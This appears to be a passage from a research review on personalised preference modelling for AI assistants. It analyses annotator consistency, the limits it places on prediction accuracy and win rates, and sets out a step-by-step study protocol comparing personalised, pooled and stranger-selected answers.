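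The human annotators' 81–87% overstates how alike they are, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five judged every pair, the table's figures correspond to splits of 5–0 on 51% of pairs, 4–1 on 22% and 3–2 on 27%. The average match would then be 85%, which is within the published range. But the majority of the other four would predict a given person's choice only about 77% of the time, with ties broken at random, and this is a fairer estimate of what a program could achieve without knowing the person.

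Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's performance and each person's consistency. The simulated users are perfectly consistent by design, but Dong and colleagues don't know how consistent the annotators are, so they assume a limit of 0.9, by analogy with the reliability of survey questions. They also point out that people are less consistent when they have no strong opinion or when two outputs barely differ.

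The limit on prediction isn't the same as the rate at which people repeat their choices. If someone repeats a share r of their choices, and errors are independent and equally likely each time, then the best possible prediction accuracy is

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If annotators repeated their choices 90% of the time, predictions could be right up to about 95% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a repeat rate of only 68% in its repeat test, which lowers the limit to 80%. If the annotators of the Reddit summaries were that inconsistent, predicting their choices from other annotators' votes, which is right 77% of the time, would already be close to the limit. The tasks are too different to treat the three-point gap as an estimate of the room for personalisation, but it shows how much that room depends on the repeat rate, which few studies measure.

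PRISM-X's self-consistency figure can't fill this gap, because participants gave the ratings and rankings it compares within minutes of each other.

Inconsistency also limits win rates. If people choose the output they really prefer in 80% of comparisons, a program that always produced that output would win only 80% of the time, and an observed win rate of 67% would mean that the program produced the preferred output about 78% of the time. UserAlign's 86% win rate on dinner suggestions is above the 80% limit, so its participants must have found their choices easier than the people in the repeat test did.

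### A protocol for a new study

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant given a dozen of one person's comparisons gives that person better answers than a model trained on everyone's choices. The following design would take each participant about an hour in total.

1. Recruit 260 people of varied ages and occupations, none of whom helped to train the feature vectors. With ten answers each in the main comparison and PReF's ρ of 0.25, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A uniform group of students might have too little disagreement for personalisation to help. At PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, participants would cost about £3,100.

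2. In the first session, give each person 12 actively selected training comparisons, with four random pairs mixed in that the program doesn't use for its estimate. Active selection gets more from a short session, while the random pairs show how well the estimate predicts ordinary choices. Offer "about the same" and "I can't decide" as separate answers, so that nobody has to invent a preference.

3. Then ask everyone for 20 questions that they would like an assistant to answer, written on the spot or copied from their chat history. People know better what they want from their own questions, and a few odd questions can't affect everybody's results.

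4. Have one current model write an ordinary answer and 16 varied candidates for each question, all of about 150 words. Select one candidate with the person's own weights, one with a pooled-preference model fitted to everyone else's choices, and one with the weights of a randomly chosen stranger. These three answers come from the same pool, so they differ only in whose preferences selected them.

5. A week later, show 20 evaluation comparisons, each on a different question. The person's own selection meets the pooled one ten times, the stranger's five times and the ordinary answer five times. The pooled model gets the most comparisons because it is probably the hardest to beat. Randomise the order and the sides, and don't tell participants how any answer came about. If both methods select the same candidate, record a tie without showing it, because personalisation has changed nothing.

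6. In the same session, repeat the four random pairs with the sides swapped. This measures how often people repeat their choices, and so how accurate any prediction could be. If the estimate predicts the first set of answers better than the second, people's preferences have probably shifted during the week.

7. Count ties as half-wins, calculate a win rate for each person, and base the interval on the spread between people. Publish the individual results too, because an average can hide a group that gains nothing.

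8. Have independent raters, who don't know how the answers were selected, check a sample for factual errors, unsafe advice and flattery. Dong and colleagues found that personalising scoring models based on Llama 2 7B could reduce their performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. A participant may prefer an answer without noticing that it is wrong.

Suppose the person's own selection wins 66% against the ordinary answer, 60% against the stranger's and 52% against the pooled one. With a margin of about 3.5 points, the 52% would be compatible with no advantage. The program would have learned something about individuals, but a company could give everyone the pooled answer and lose very little. If the last figure were 58% instead, the twelve comparisons would be worthwhile, at least for people willing to answer them.
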